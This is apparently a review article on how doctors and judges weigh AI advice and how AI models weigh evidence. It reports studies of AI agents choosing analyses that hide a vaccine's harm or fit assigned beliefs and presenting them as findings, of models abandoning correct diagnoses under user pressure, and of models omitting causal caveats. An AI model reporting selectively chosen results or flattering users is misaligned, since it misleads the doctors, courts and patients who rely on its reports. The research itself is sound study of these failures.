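Suppose a doctor examines a patient with a cough and concludes that he doesn't have pneumonia. If the AI system labels his X-ray clear, he goes home. If it flags the X-ray, a second doctor examines him without knowing the first doctor's conclusion or the system's result. Her diagnosis determines whether he gets treatment or goes home, so the first doctor never has to decide whether to believe the flag.

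To see what the rule does on average, suppose each doctor is right 75% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 400 cases:

- The doctor and the system are both right in 270 and both wrong in 10. The rule accepts their answer in all 280.
- Only the system is right in 90 cases, and only the doctor in 30. The second doctor settles these 120 and gets three-quarters of them right, which is 90.

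The rule therefore gives the right answer in 360 cases, or 90%. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, and people whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. If the doctor had seen the advice and responded at these rates, she would have been right in about 325 cases, or 81%.

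In this example, the rule is no more accurate than the system alone, which is also right in 360 cases. Its advantage is that a doctor has approved every final answer. The rule would be less accurate if people and the AI found the same cases hard. In the data, the second person was right in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, the rule would get about 348 of the 400 cases right.

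Berger and colleagues tested the rule on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They used answers that people had given without AI advice to work out what the rule would have decided. On average, the rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the advice, and it did at least slightly better in every dataset.

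The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the AI's advice, because those people were good at keeping their own answers. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. With a worse system, or one that had begun to fail unnoticed, the rule could do more harm than giving people advice.

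The rule also needs a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to senior experts, since they would see only the disputed cases. But in the datasets, nobody knew their answer would settle a dispute. A senior doctor who knew this might take more care, or might guess that a junior colleague had disagreed with the machine and side with one of them. A live trial would be needed to find out.

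### Evidence for both sides

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems set out the evidence for and against each possibility instead of recommending an answer. He calls this *evaluative AI*. For a patient with a cough, a system might list fever and crackles in the lungs as evidence for pneumonia and a clear X-ray as evidence against it, then do the same for a viral infection. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) quotes Miller's aim of reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI while making better use of human expertise.

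Without a recommendation, the doctor has no single answer to defer to. But weighing several lists takes more effort than reading one label, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer the simple recommendation. The doctor also chooses which possibilities to explore, so one who hopes for a viral infection might look mainly at the evidence for it.

A simpler form of balance is to show people a model's arguments for both possible answers. Recchia and colleagues did this with half of their participants before the participants discussed each question with the model. Those who read the arguments typically multiplied their odds on the model's preferred answer by about three, compared with about five for those who did not. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so its answer alone had a likelihood ratio of three. Reading both arguments seems to have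 brought the weight people gave the model closer to what its accuracy justified.

The benefit was still small. People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The probabilities stated by those who read both were also slightly less accurate by a standard measure. Participants had no special expertise in the subjects, so probably few had strong views to protect.

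People with strong views may respond differently to balanced evidence. In Charles Lord and colleagues' death penalty experiment, supporters and opponents both became more extreme after reading one study on each side. The experiment didn't involve AI, but if a system listed evidence for and against a diagnosis that a doctor was already committed to, she would have the same chance to accept one list and find fault with the other.

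Asking people to argue against themselves seems to work better than giving them the other side's arguments to read. Kourtidis and colleagues cite experiments in which people who argued against their own view, or for an alternative, became less overconfident and showed less anchoring and confirmation bias. A decision-support system could ask a doctor to write down the best reason to believe a flag before she overrides it. But she might write a token sentence just to get past the screen, which would take time without affecting her decision.

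### Too much weight or a convenient weight

Reducing automation bias won't necessarily reduce motivated reasoning. Suppose a doctor gives an AI system's flag its full weight when she welcomes it and half its weight when she doesn't. A warning about the system's average accuracy might lower both weights by a fifth, to 0.8 and 0.4. She would rely on the system less, but would still give welcome flags twice as much weight as unwelcome ones.

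None of these trials gave participants a reason to want a particular answer, so we can only infer how the changes they tested would affect motivated reasoning. The table separates those inferences from what researchers have measured.

| Design | Likely effect on motivated reasoning | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and warning light | A red light could give a doctor an excuse to reject unwelcome advice | Performance when half the advice contains planted errors |
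| Recording a judgement first | Could expose a convenient change of mind, or give her an answer to defend | Accuracy with usually good advice |
| Early list of diagnoses | Could raise an unwelcome possibility before she has settled on an answer | Accuracy, and biased evaluation of evidence without an assigned motive |
| Hiding doubtful predictions | Could remove evidence against the answer she prefers | Automation bias |
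| Separate judgements | Stops her from discounting the advice, but not from misreading the patient | Accuracy, using existing answers |
| Arguments for both sides | Could let her choose the side she prefers | Deference to a model among people without expertise |

Separate judgements offer the most direct protection, because the doctor has no chance to dismiss a flag she doesn't like. But if the system wrongly labels the X-ray clear and she wants the patient to go home, they agree and nobody checks. If they disagree because full wards have led her to talk herself out of a diagnosis, the second doctor may be under the same pressure.

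A doctor could also decide how she will treat advice before she sees it. She would record her estimate, then what she would do if the system flagged the X-ray and if it didn't. She would have to decide how much weight to give a flag before knowing whether the advice disagreed with her estimate. The evidence Kunda reviewed gives some reason to expect this to help, since people who expected to justify a verdict judged more fairly only if they knew they would have to before they saw the evidence. The doctor would need to be free to change her plan if she learned something new about the patient, and a motivated doctor could use that freedom as an excuse. But a record of her plan would at least let a colleague ask what had changed.

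## How AI systems themselves weigh conflicting evidence: tests

A doctor can weigh an AI system's advice perfectly and still make the wrong decision if the system weighed its own evidence badly. The risk is greatest with language models, which can now choose how to analyse data and which results to report. Researchers test how a model weighs evidence by giving it the same evidence many times while changing a label, an instruction or the user's stated opinion. Many models change their conclusions, though some do so far less than others.

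### One dataset, three labels

Yang's study, from August 2026, tested four AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code on their own: Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. In 1,800 runs, the agents analysed invented data on medicine, elections and military conflict. The medical task had four steps:

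1. Yang repeatedly asked each model which of two claims was more likely to be true. All four rated alcohol as the likeliest cause of throat cancer and COVID-19 vaccination as the least likely, with an unnamed "exposure X" in between.
2. Yang generated records for 20,000 patients in which an exposure really did raise the risk of throat cancer.
3. Yang labelled the exposure as vaccination, exposure X or alcohol, and left the numbers unchanged.
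4. Each agent analysed the records as it saw fit, reported an estimate and answered yes or no to whether the exposure caused cancer.

The estimate depended on which other differences between patients the agent adjusted for. Adjusting for facts recorded before the exposure, such as existing illnesses, gave the right answer, an 80% to 90% increase in the odds of cancer. Adjusting for doctor's visits and medicines recorded afterwards made the harm look smaller or disappear. That adjustment is a mistake because an exposure that makes people ill also leads them to visit the doctor, so comparing only patients with the same number of visits can hide part of the harm.

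Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with this mistake in 66% of vaccine runs and 6% of alcohol runs. This difference alone doesn't show motivated reasoning, because the agent might have had a general reason to adjust vaccine data for later visits, such as vaccinated people seeing doctors more often anyway.

Yang therefore did another 600 runs with a reversed version, in which the exposure was harmless but adjusting for later visits and medicines made it look harmful. An agent with a general view about vaccine data should make the same adjustment in both versions. An agent that picks whichever analysis gives the expected result should stop making it for vaccines and start making it for alcohol. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent preferred the mistaken analysis.

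| | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The vaccine columns give the strongest evidence. Claude and GLM-5.2 usually made the adjustment when it made the vaccine look safe, and never when it made the vaccine look harmful. The alcohol results are weaker evidence. When the exposure was harmless, GLM-5.2 made the mistake in 20% of alcohol runs and no vaccine runs, but Claude never made it.

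Yang also counted how many commands each agent ran after first reaching the right analysis. When the exposure was harmful, all four ran more if it was a vaccine. Claude averaged 4.5 for the vaccine and 1.1 for alcohol. This is weaker evidence, since an honest analyst would also double-check a surprising result.

An honest analyst could also, to some extent, choose a method by its result. A doctor whose thermometer reads 50°C rightly blames the thermometer, and an agent unsure which analysis is correct could likewise treat an implausible answer as a sign that it had picked the wrong one. But the agent then reports its estimate as a finding from the data. A doctor who already doubts that vaccines cause cancer would combine that estimate with her own doubts, counting much the same prior belief twice.

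Prior beliefs can also affect the conclusion without affecting the analysis. When the exposure was harmful, Gemini answered "yes" 70 percentage points more often for alcohol than for the vaccine, but it preferred the mistaken analysis in only 8% of vaccine runs. So in most vaccine runs, it answered "no" without relying on that mistake. This fits Bayesian reasoning from a strong prior, but it could mislead a user who wanted to know only what the data showed.

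GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent agent. Its yes-or-no answers hardly varied with the label in the medical and military tasks, and Yang found that it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results. But when the exposure was harmless, it reported harm in 26% of vaccine runs, 32% of alcohol runs and 40% of runs with the unnamed exposure.

The other two tasks produced similar differences in conclusions but less evidence of selective analysis. Agents looking at the same voting records reported more manipulation when the label was Venezuela than when it was the United States. They also gave an attacker better odds when the label was Turkey and Cyprus than when it was China and Taiwan.

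Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between the alcohol and vaccine runs. With the original instructions, GLM-5.2 identified the harmful exposure as a cause of cancer in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccine runs, a gap of 88 points. The gap fell to 72 points when the model was told to estimate the total effect of the exposure, and to 54 when it was also told that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. A hospital could write such instructions only if someone there already knew which analysis was right.

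Developers have released newer models since Yang's study. The four agents differed so much from one another that their results are a poor guide to how a newer one would behave.

### Giving an agent a belief

Yang's agents had whatever leanings their training gave them. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) instead assigned beliefs to agents, which then analysed real data on four disputed questions. For one question, whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, some agents received a short paragraph stating a pro-immigration view and others an anti-immigration view. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and were also told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

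The two groups of agents reached opposing conclusions. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views on immigration, who had analysed the same data in an earlier study. The agents still disagreed after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. Although prior beliefs can justify different conclusions about the world, they can't justify finding different patterns in scrambled data.

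In the researchers' logs, the groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents tried analyses that suited their assigned views. The gap widened again when each agent picked its final result. Early on, two agents got almost the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and tried another. People who read studies of the death penalty showed the same bias, finding more fault with studies that contradicted their views.

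Reading the final reports would not have revealed this bias. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of them, and at least two of three human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The experts often disagreed with one another, so a pass from any one of them is weak evidence that a report was sound. But most of the analyses seem to have been defensible individually, and the bias lay in which ones the agents chose to run and report.

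Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the defensible analyses of the same data. They call this the m-value:

m = 2 × share of defensible analyses with a result at least as extreme in the same direction

If 30 of 2,000 defensible analyses give an estimate as low as the reported one, its m-value is 0.03. Among the human teams' results on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random. AI agents can generate the comparison set of analyses for about $100, but a weakness of the m-value is that if the agents share a leaning, their comparison set will lean the same way.

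Assigned identities can influence simpler tasks too. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Saloni Dash and colleagues in which giving models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender changed their performance on tasks. Dash and colleagues called this human-like motivated reasoning.

Pate and colleagues tested ten models, mostly without assigned identities, and found no such resemblance. They repeated four political experiments that other researchers had run on people and published between 2013 and 2016. In one, participants gave their opinion of an energy law. Some were told they would have to justify their party affiliation, which made them agree with their party more, while others were told they would have to justify their opinion of the law. These instructions did not shift the models' answers in the way they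 had shifted people's, and no model's results correlated strongly with the human results.

These results don't show that models are free of motivated reasoning. An instruction to defend one's party can't have much effect on a model that has no party. Adding demographic details in one of the four experiments didn't produce the human pattern either, but a model could still favour conclusions in ways that people don't. Many models refused to answer so often that only three answered enough questions in all four experiments for a full comparison.

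How much freedom the AI systems had may also explain why Miao's agents showed a bias and Pate's models did not. Miao's agents could try 100 analyses and discard 99, while Pate's models gave a few numerical ratings. GLM-5.2's bias in Yang's study likewise shrank as the instructions left it less to decide.

### The order of the evidence

Courts hear evidence in sequence, but under Bayes' rule the order shouldn't affect the conclusion. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether order affects the judgments of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The models read six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Each case had one incriminating passage and one exonerating passage, presented in either order. In half of the conditions, the model also had to rate guilt after the first passage.

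Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people in Poland had assessed the same cases in an earlier experiment, so the researchers could compare the models with humans.

| | Average guilt rating, incriminating evidence first | Average guilt rating, incriminating evidence last | Difference | Difference when also rating halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
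| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Both models and the people gave more weight to the evidence that came last. One might expect the reverse from a coherence shift, in which an early leaning changes how people read later evidence. The effect also isn't motivated reasoning, since nothing in the task favoured either verdict.

Order still affected the newer model, but much less. Asking for a rating halfway through made order matter more for both models and for people. It also made GPT-4o harsher, by 0.7 points when the incriminating evidence came first and 1.3 points when it came last. A court that asked such a model for a provisional view before giving it all the evidence could therefore change the model's final view.

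Bessis and colleagues also tried telling the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their answers. For GPT-4o, only the instruction to reason carefully reliably reduced the effect of order. The effect shrank by about a third of a point but did not disappear.

### Skilled advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how AI judges weigh opposing arguments written by AI advocates. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so none had an undisputed right answer. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups, using different models or the same model with more or less reasoning, then read one argument from each side and picked a winner.

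Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, a judge that decided only on the merits would let each advocate win about half the time. The researchers measured persuadability as the distance from that:

persuadability = stronger advocate's share of wins − 50%

On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. For the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the average was 60% to 63%. In contests between the strongest and weakest advocates, the figure ranged from 63% to over 90%.

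A judge should respond to good arguments, such as a point of law that only one advocate spots, so the ideal figure may not be exactly 50%. To test whether better arguments explained the results, the researchers gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. This should have helped the weaker advocates catch up, but it made only a small difference for most judges. The weaker advocates may have lost on presentation, or they may have been unable to use the summary well.

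Suttle and Lillis warn that a model can score low on persuadability because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, and so decides at random or by which argument comes first. GPT-5-nano, a small model, was less persuadable with minimal reasoning than any of those large models. The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* reports that larger models were somewhat less persuadable overall, but even the least persuadable were sensitive to how good the arguments were.

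Human judges may be persuadable too, but these contests did not measure by how much. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, that a more persuadable decision-maker gives a greater advantage to whoever can afford the best advocate.

### When the user names the answer

A doctor who types "I think this is viral, do you agree?" gives the model an opinion as well as a question. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such opinions change a model's diagnosis. Nine models read 1,391 cases and listed the five most likely diagnoses for each. Another model, playing the patient, then sent three messages insisting on a particular wrong diagnosis, without adding any symptoms or test results.

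The models ended up putting the patient's wrong diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations. This rose to 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one. The two newest commercial models did better, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some patients claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, accepted the invented disease half the time. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it 2.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

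These figures understate the problem, because in another 19.5% of conversations the models switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. When patients expressed doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65% of the time, so they were reacting largely to the objection itself. On questions adapted from medical licensing exams, even the two commercial models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy when a patient pressed for a close but wrong diagnosis.

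Even when the models had given a diagnosis their highest confidence rating, they abandoned it 27% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, after a patient simply disagreed. Manoranjan and colleagues had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before they answer.

The timing of a user's false claim may affect whether a model accepts it. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, using 500 medical questions and a false claim about each. The models endorsed the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. The two rates measure slightly different things, because the second excludes cases where the model first answered incorrectly. An earlier benchmark, SycEval, found the opposite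 effect of timing.

These rates are much lower than those Manoranjan and colleagues found, perhaps because the tasks were so different. Users in Ping's study objected once to an answer about general medical information, while patients in Manoranjan's objected three times to a diagnosis, which is easier to dispute.

Other details of the trials by Ping and colleagues suggest that the models did not weigh the user's claims well:

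- Users who said they were physicians had 2.6 times the odds of winning the model over after it had answered, compared with lay people. That might be reasonable, since physicians are usually better informed. But self-described medical students had 2.2 times the odds and nurses only 1.2 times, which is hard to explain by expertise.
- Citing fake sources made a false claim more persuasive when it came with the question, but less persuasive when it came as an objection. The models' written reasoning examined the sources more closely in the second case.
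- Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced errors but did not eliminate them. After an objection, models with the right answer in front of them still gave it up 6.3% of the time.

In legal work, a model may build on a client's whole story without openly agreeing with any of it. *DLawBench* (2026), a test based on simulated consultations, found that models accepted the client's account as their starting point and used real legal knowledge to support it. A lawyer might find this harder to notice than a factual error, because the legal reasoning can be competent even when the client's story is wrong.

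Larger models were harder to sway in one study and easier in another. In tests by Manoranjan and colleagues, larger models generally changed their diagnoses less than smaller ones from the same family. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that larger models made better use of valid legal authorities but were also more easily misled by false ones. Giving more weight to anything that looks authoritative could explain both legal results.

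A user can also influence a model without stating an opinion. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four leading models business data that showed a correlation but did not establish causation. The models warned about this at least 92% of the time when asked for academic scrutiny, but no more than 18% of the time when asked for practical advice. Asking them to reconsider the causal relationships restored the warning in at least 71% of cases, so they could recognise the problem but usually left it out when giving advice. A doctor who asks how to treat a patient may therefore get fewer caveats than one who asks what the evidence shows.

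### Sycophancy or reasonable updating?

A model should take its user's opinion into account. Suppose it puts the chance of pneumonia at 80% and the chance of a viral infection at 20%, and the doctor says she thinks it's viral. If doctors are right in 70% of such cases, and her opinion rests on evidence the model wasn't given, the opinion has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The model should lower its estimate for pneumonia to 63% and still name pneumonia as the more likely diagnosis. Dropping to 20% would require a likelihood ratio of 16. If she is relying on the same chart the model was given, its estimate should stay above 63%.

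*BASIL* (2025) applies this kind of benchmark to language models. It measures how far a user's opinion shifts a model's estimate beyond what the evidence justifies, and whether the shift moves the model closer to or further from Bayes' rule. An unjustified shift can still improve the estimate of a model that normally updates too little. Sycophancy significantly increased errors for most of the models that updated too much.

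*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tests models without needing a right answer, by nudging a model towards a position and then away from it. If the nudges had no effect, the model would agree with the position equally often both times. Most of the six models agreed more when nudged towards it, but on open-ended debates Claude Haiku agreed less when the user pushed hard. A doctor would be no better off with that model, because its answer would still depend on how firmly she phrased the question.

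*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as giving the user's beliefs more weight than they deserve, and finds that existing ways of reducing it also make models less responsive to new information in general. For example, a model trained to ignore a doctor's mistaken hunch might also give too little weight to her report of a crackle in the patient's lung.

### Does agreement make people surer?

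If a model agrees too readily, its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis and asks a model for a second opinion. An independent model might agree in 90% of the cases where she is right and 10% of the cases where she is wrong, so its agreement should make her 95% sure. If the model is sycophantic and agrees in 30% of the cases where she is wrong, instead of 10%, she should be only 88% sure. She can't tell from a single answer which kind of model she has.

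In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants became surer of their diagnoses when the AI voice agreed. They didn't know that its agreement was scripted and so carried no information. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, agreement had hardly any effect on people who were already confident.

Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which such warnings changed how people saw an AI system but not how much it influenced them. A more direct remedy is to withhold the user's opinion until the model has answered, although a doctor could still undo this by objecting to the answer.

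### Whether "motivated" is the right word

Kunda's definition of motivated reasoning requires a wish, and whether an AI system can want anything is disputed. Yang's broader definition avoids this question because it requires only a prior belief to protect. Under Kunda's definition, Yang's results look more like confirmation bias, because Yang measured which claims the models rated as likely, not which ones they favoured.

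Training might still bias a model toward some conclusions, much as a wish can bias a person. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Okumura cites evidence that people give higher ratings to answers that match their expectations. A model could therefore learn to favour welcome conclusions, including ones it would rate as unlikely if nobody had expressed a view. Training could also explain the vaccine results. If developers trained the agents to avoid spreading misinformation about vaccines, the agents might have become less likely to report that a vaccine causes cancer, whatever probability they gave to the claim. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need topics on which the answer a model rates as likely differs from the one its training rewards.

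Okumura describes only changes in the models' output and makes no claim about what goes on inside them. That approach is reasonable for people who have to use these systems. A doctor can test a model without knowing whether it has any preference about her patient's diagnosis. She can present the same case in two separate conversations, one with her own opinion and one without, and compare the answers. She can also change a test result and see whether the answer now includes criticism of the test.

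## What judges do with risk scores and AI assistants: court records, field trials and interviews

Judges often override risk assessment instruments. In one American city, most judges predicted defendants' behaviour less accurately than the instrument when they overrode it. Judges also become more lenient when an instrument recommends leniency, even if they could already see the risk score behind the recommendation. These findings come from court records, which contain judges' decisions but not their beliefs about the defendants.

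### Why court records are hard to read

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and 12 of the 80 miss court or commit another offence. A risk assessment instrument would also have released 80, including 15 people she jailed. Nobody knows how those 15 would have behaved, which is known as the selective labels problem. Researchers could assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, but this would probably understate their risk if the judge jailed them for something the score doesn't cover, such as a threat to a witness.

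Judges may also have aims besides reducing the risk of reoffending. Sentences usually reflect just punishment and deterrence too, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts. A judge may therefore imprison someone she thinks is unlikely to reoffend.

An override is ambiguous for the same reason. The judge may think the instrument's estimate is wrong for this defendant. She may accept the estimate but be willing to tolerate more risk, or less, or she may worry about how a release would look in the newspapers. Only the first of these is a disagreement about the evidence.

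### Overrides at equal release rates

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

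The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. This reduces the problem of other aims, but judges can still differ in how much risk they accept. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

1. They took the judge's release rate, say 83%, and found the score below which the algorithm would also have released 83% of defendants.
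2. They estimated how many of the defendants below that score would have committed misconduct if judges had released all of them.
3. They subtracted this figure from the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge actually released.

The difference is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release fewer of them. A positive difference means the judge is worse than the algorithm at identifying the risky defendants.

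The second step accounts for the missing outcomes. Judges in this court work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random. Suppose that among defendants below a certain score, one judge releases 80%, of whom 12% commit misconduct, and a more lenient judge releases 90%, of whom 13% do. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives a misconduct rate of 14%. The researchers extrapolated this way from all the judges' records. Many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so they usually did not have to extrapolate far.

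At equal release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the algorithm uses. They seem to differ in how they used other information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the original algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so the additional information they considered was useful. The other judges did worse than their imitation, so they would have done better to apply their own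 habits consistently to the algorithm's inputs and ignore everything else.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from pretrial officers, such as a warning that the defendant was a danger to a witness. In a survey, they rated race and other demographic factors as more important than the better judges did. The better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

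These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers could not reliably measure how well any individual judge had done. They also had unusually good information about what the judges knew, because they had the written reports. Judges in this court generally decide from such a report before a video hearing of less than five minutes. A judge who listens to lawyers and witnesses might have more useful information to add.

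For most of these judges, the result looks like automation neglect, since they would have done better to give the algorithm more weight and their own impressions less. But nobody asked the judges for probabilities, so we can't tell from the records how far each score changed their minds. They may have believed the scores and overridden them for other reasons. The results were similar for each of missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, so they can't be explained by a special concern with one kind of misconduct. However, a judge who releases a man so that he can keep his job would count as making a mistake.

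The weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, but misconduct rates did not detectably change. The earlier case may have made violence seem more likely than it was, or it may have made the judges fear the consequences for themselves if they released the wrong person.

### Who got leniency in Virginia

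Virginia introduced a risk assessment instrument for sentencing in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2024 study by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that an offender's age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than the instrument advised. Race also predicted departures from the advice, but toward longer sentences for Black offenders.

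Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against Black offenders may explain the racial difference. The other departures are harder to assess, because sentencing judges may legitimately consider more than risk. For example, an instrument may score a 19-year-old as high-risk because young people reoffend more often. A judge can fully accept that score and still shorten his sentence because she thinks his age makes him less to blame.

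This selective leniency has a downside even when each decision is defensible. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the instrument would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The estimate is tentative because they had to assume that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released ones with the same scores.

The instrument's influence on judges also declined over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were growing dependent on it. Judges might have learned that the scores were not very informative, or the pressure to use a new tool might have worn off.

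### Recommendations as cover

In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's recommendation changed from release to detention. The score and the recommendation changed together, so we can't tell from this drop which of them influenced the judges. A policy change in Kentucky allowed Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, to separate their effects.

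In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, for anyone a risk assessment instrument rated as low or moderate risk. Judges could already see whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk, and the state did not change how risk was calculated. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reasons that the new recommendation should not have changed judges' decisions if they care about the instrument only as a source of information.

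Albright compared the change in judges' bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and by around 40% for those just below the line between moderate and high risk.

These figures overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had used risk levels before the policy, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges appeared to have used them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the moderate–high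 line.

Another check was limited to defendants charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges would have learned nothing new from a "low risk" label for these defendants, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that if a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. Suppose she considers a release that goes wrong three times as bad as setting bail needlessly. She will set bail whenever the risk is above 25%. If the recommendation makes a bad release half as bad for her, her threshold rises to 40%. A defendant with a 30% risk is now released, although she thinks him as dangerous as before. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a similar mechanism in their theory of recommendations as defaults.

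Reputational cover fits the Kentucky results, but so do other explanations. A judge who thinks the legislature is entitled to set bail policy might follow its recommendation out of respect rather than to protect her reputation. Another might find it easier to accept a default than to think about each case. Judges may also have learned from the recommendation that the people behind the instrument considered a "moderate" risk low enough for release. That could explain some of the change near the line, though hardly the change for people with no risk factors. Albright measured decisions, not blame, and describes the results as consistent with cover.

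An earlier finding gives some support to the reputational account. In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright reported that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. The recommendation therefore widened a racial gap, even though it was the same for everyone. This happened mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges treated the two groups differently. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation offers less political cover in more racially mixed places. Heavier caseloads or different views about bail could also explain why those judges responded less.

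Elections offer another test, since an approaching vote changes the consequences of a mistake for a judge but not how dangerous a defendant is. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. This is good evidence that public pressure affects whether judges follow advice, but weaker evidence that they use the advice as cover. A judge who simply wanted to look tough on crime would also detain more high-risk defendants before an election, with or without an algorithm.

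In a 2012 study that Albright cites, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl examined cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. They found that mistakenly high or low recommendations affected the sentences judges gave. The judges could in principle have noticed the errors, so this resembles an error of commission, although the advice came from a worksheet, not an AI system.

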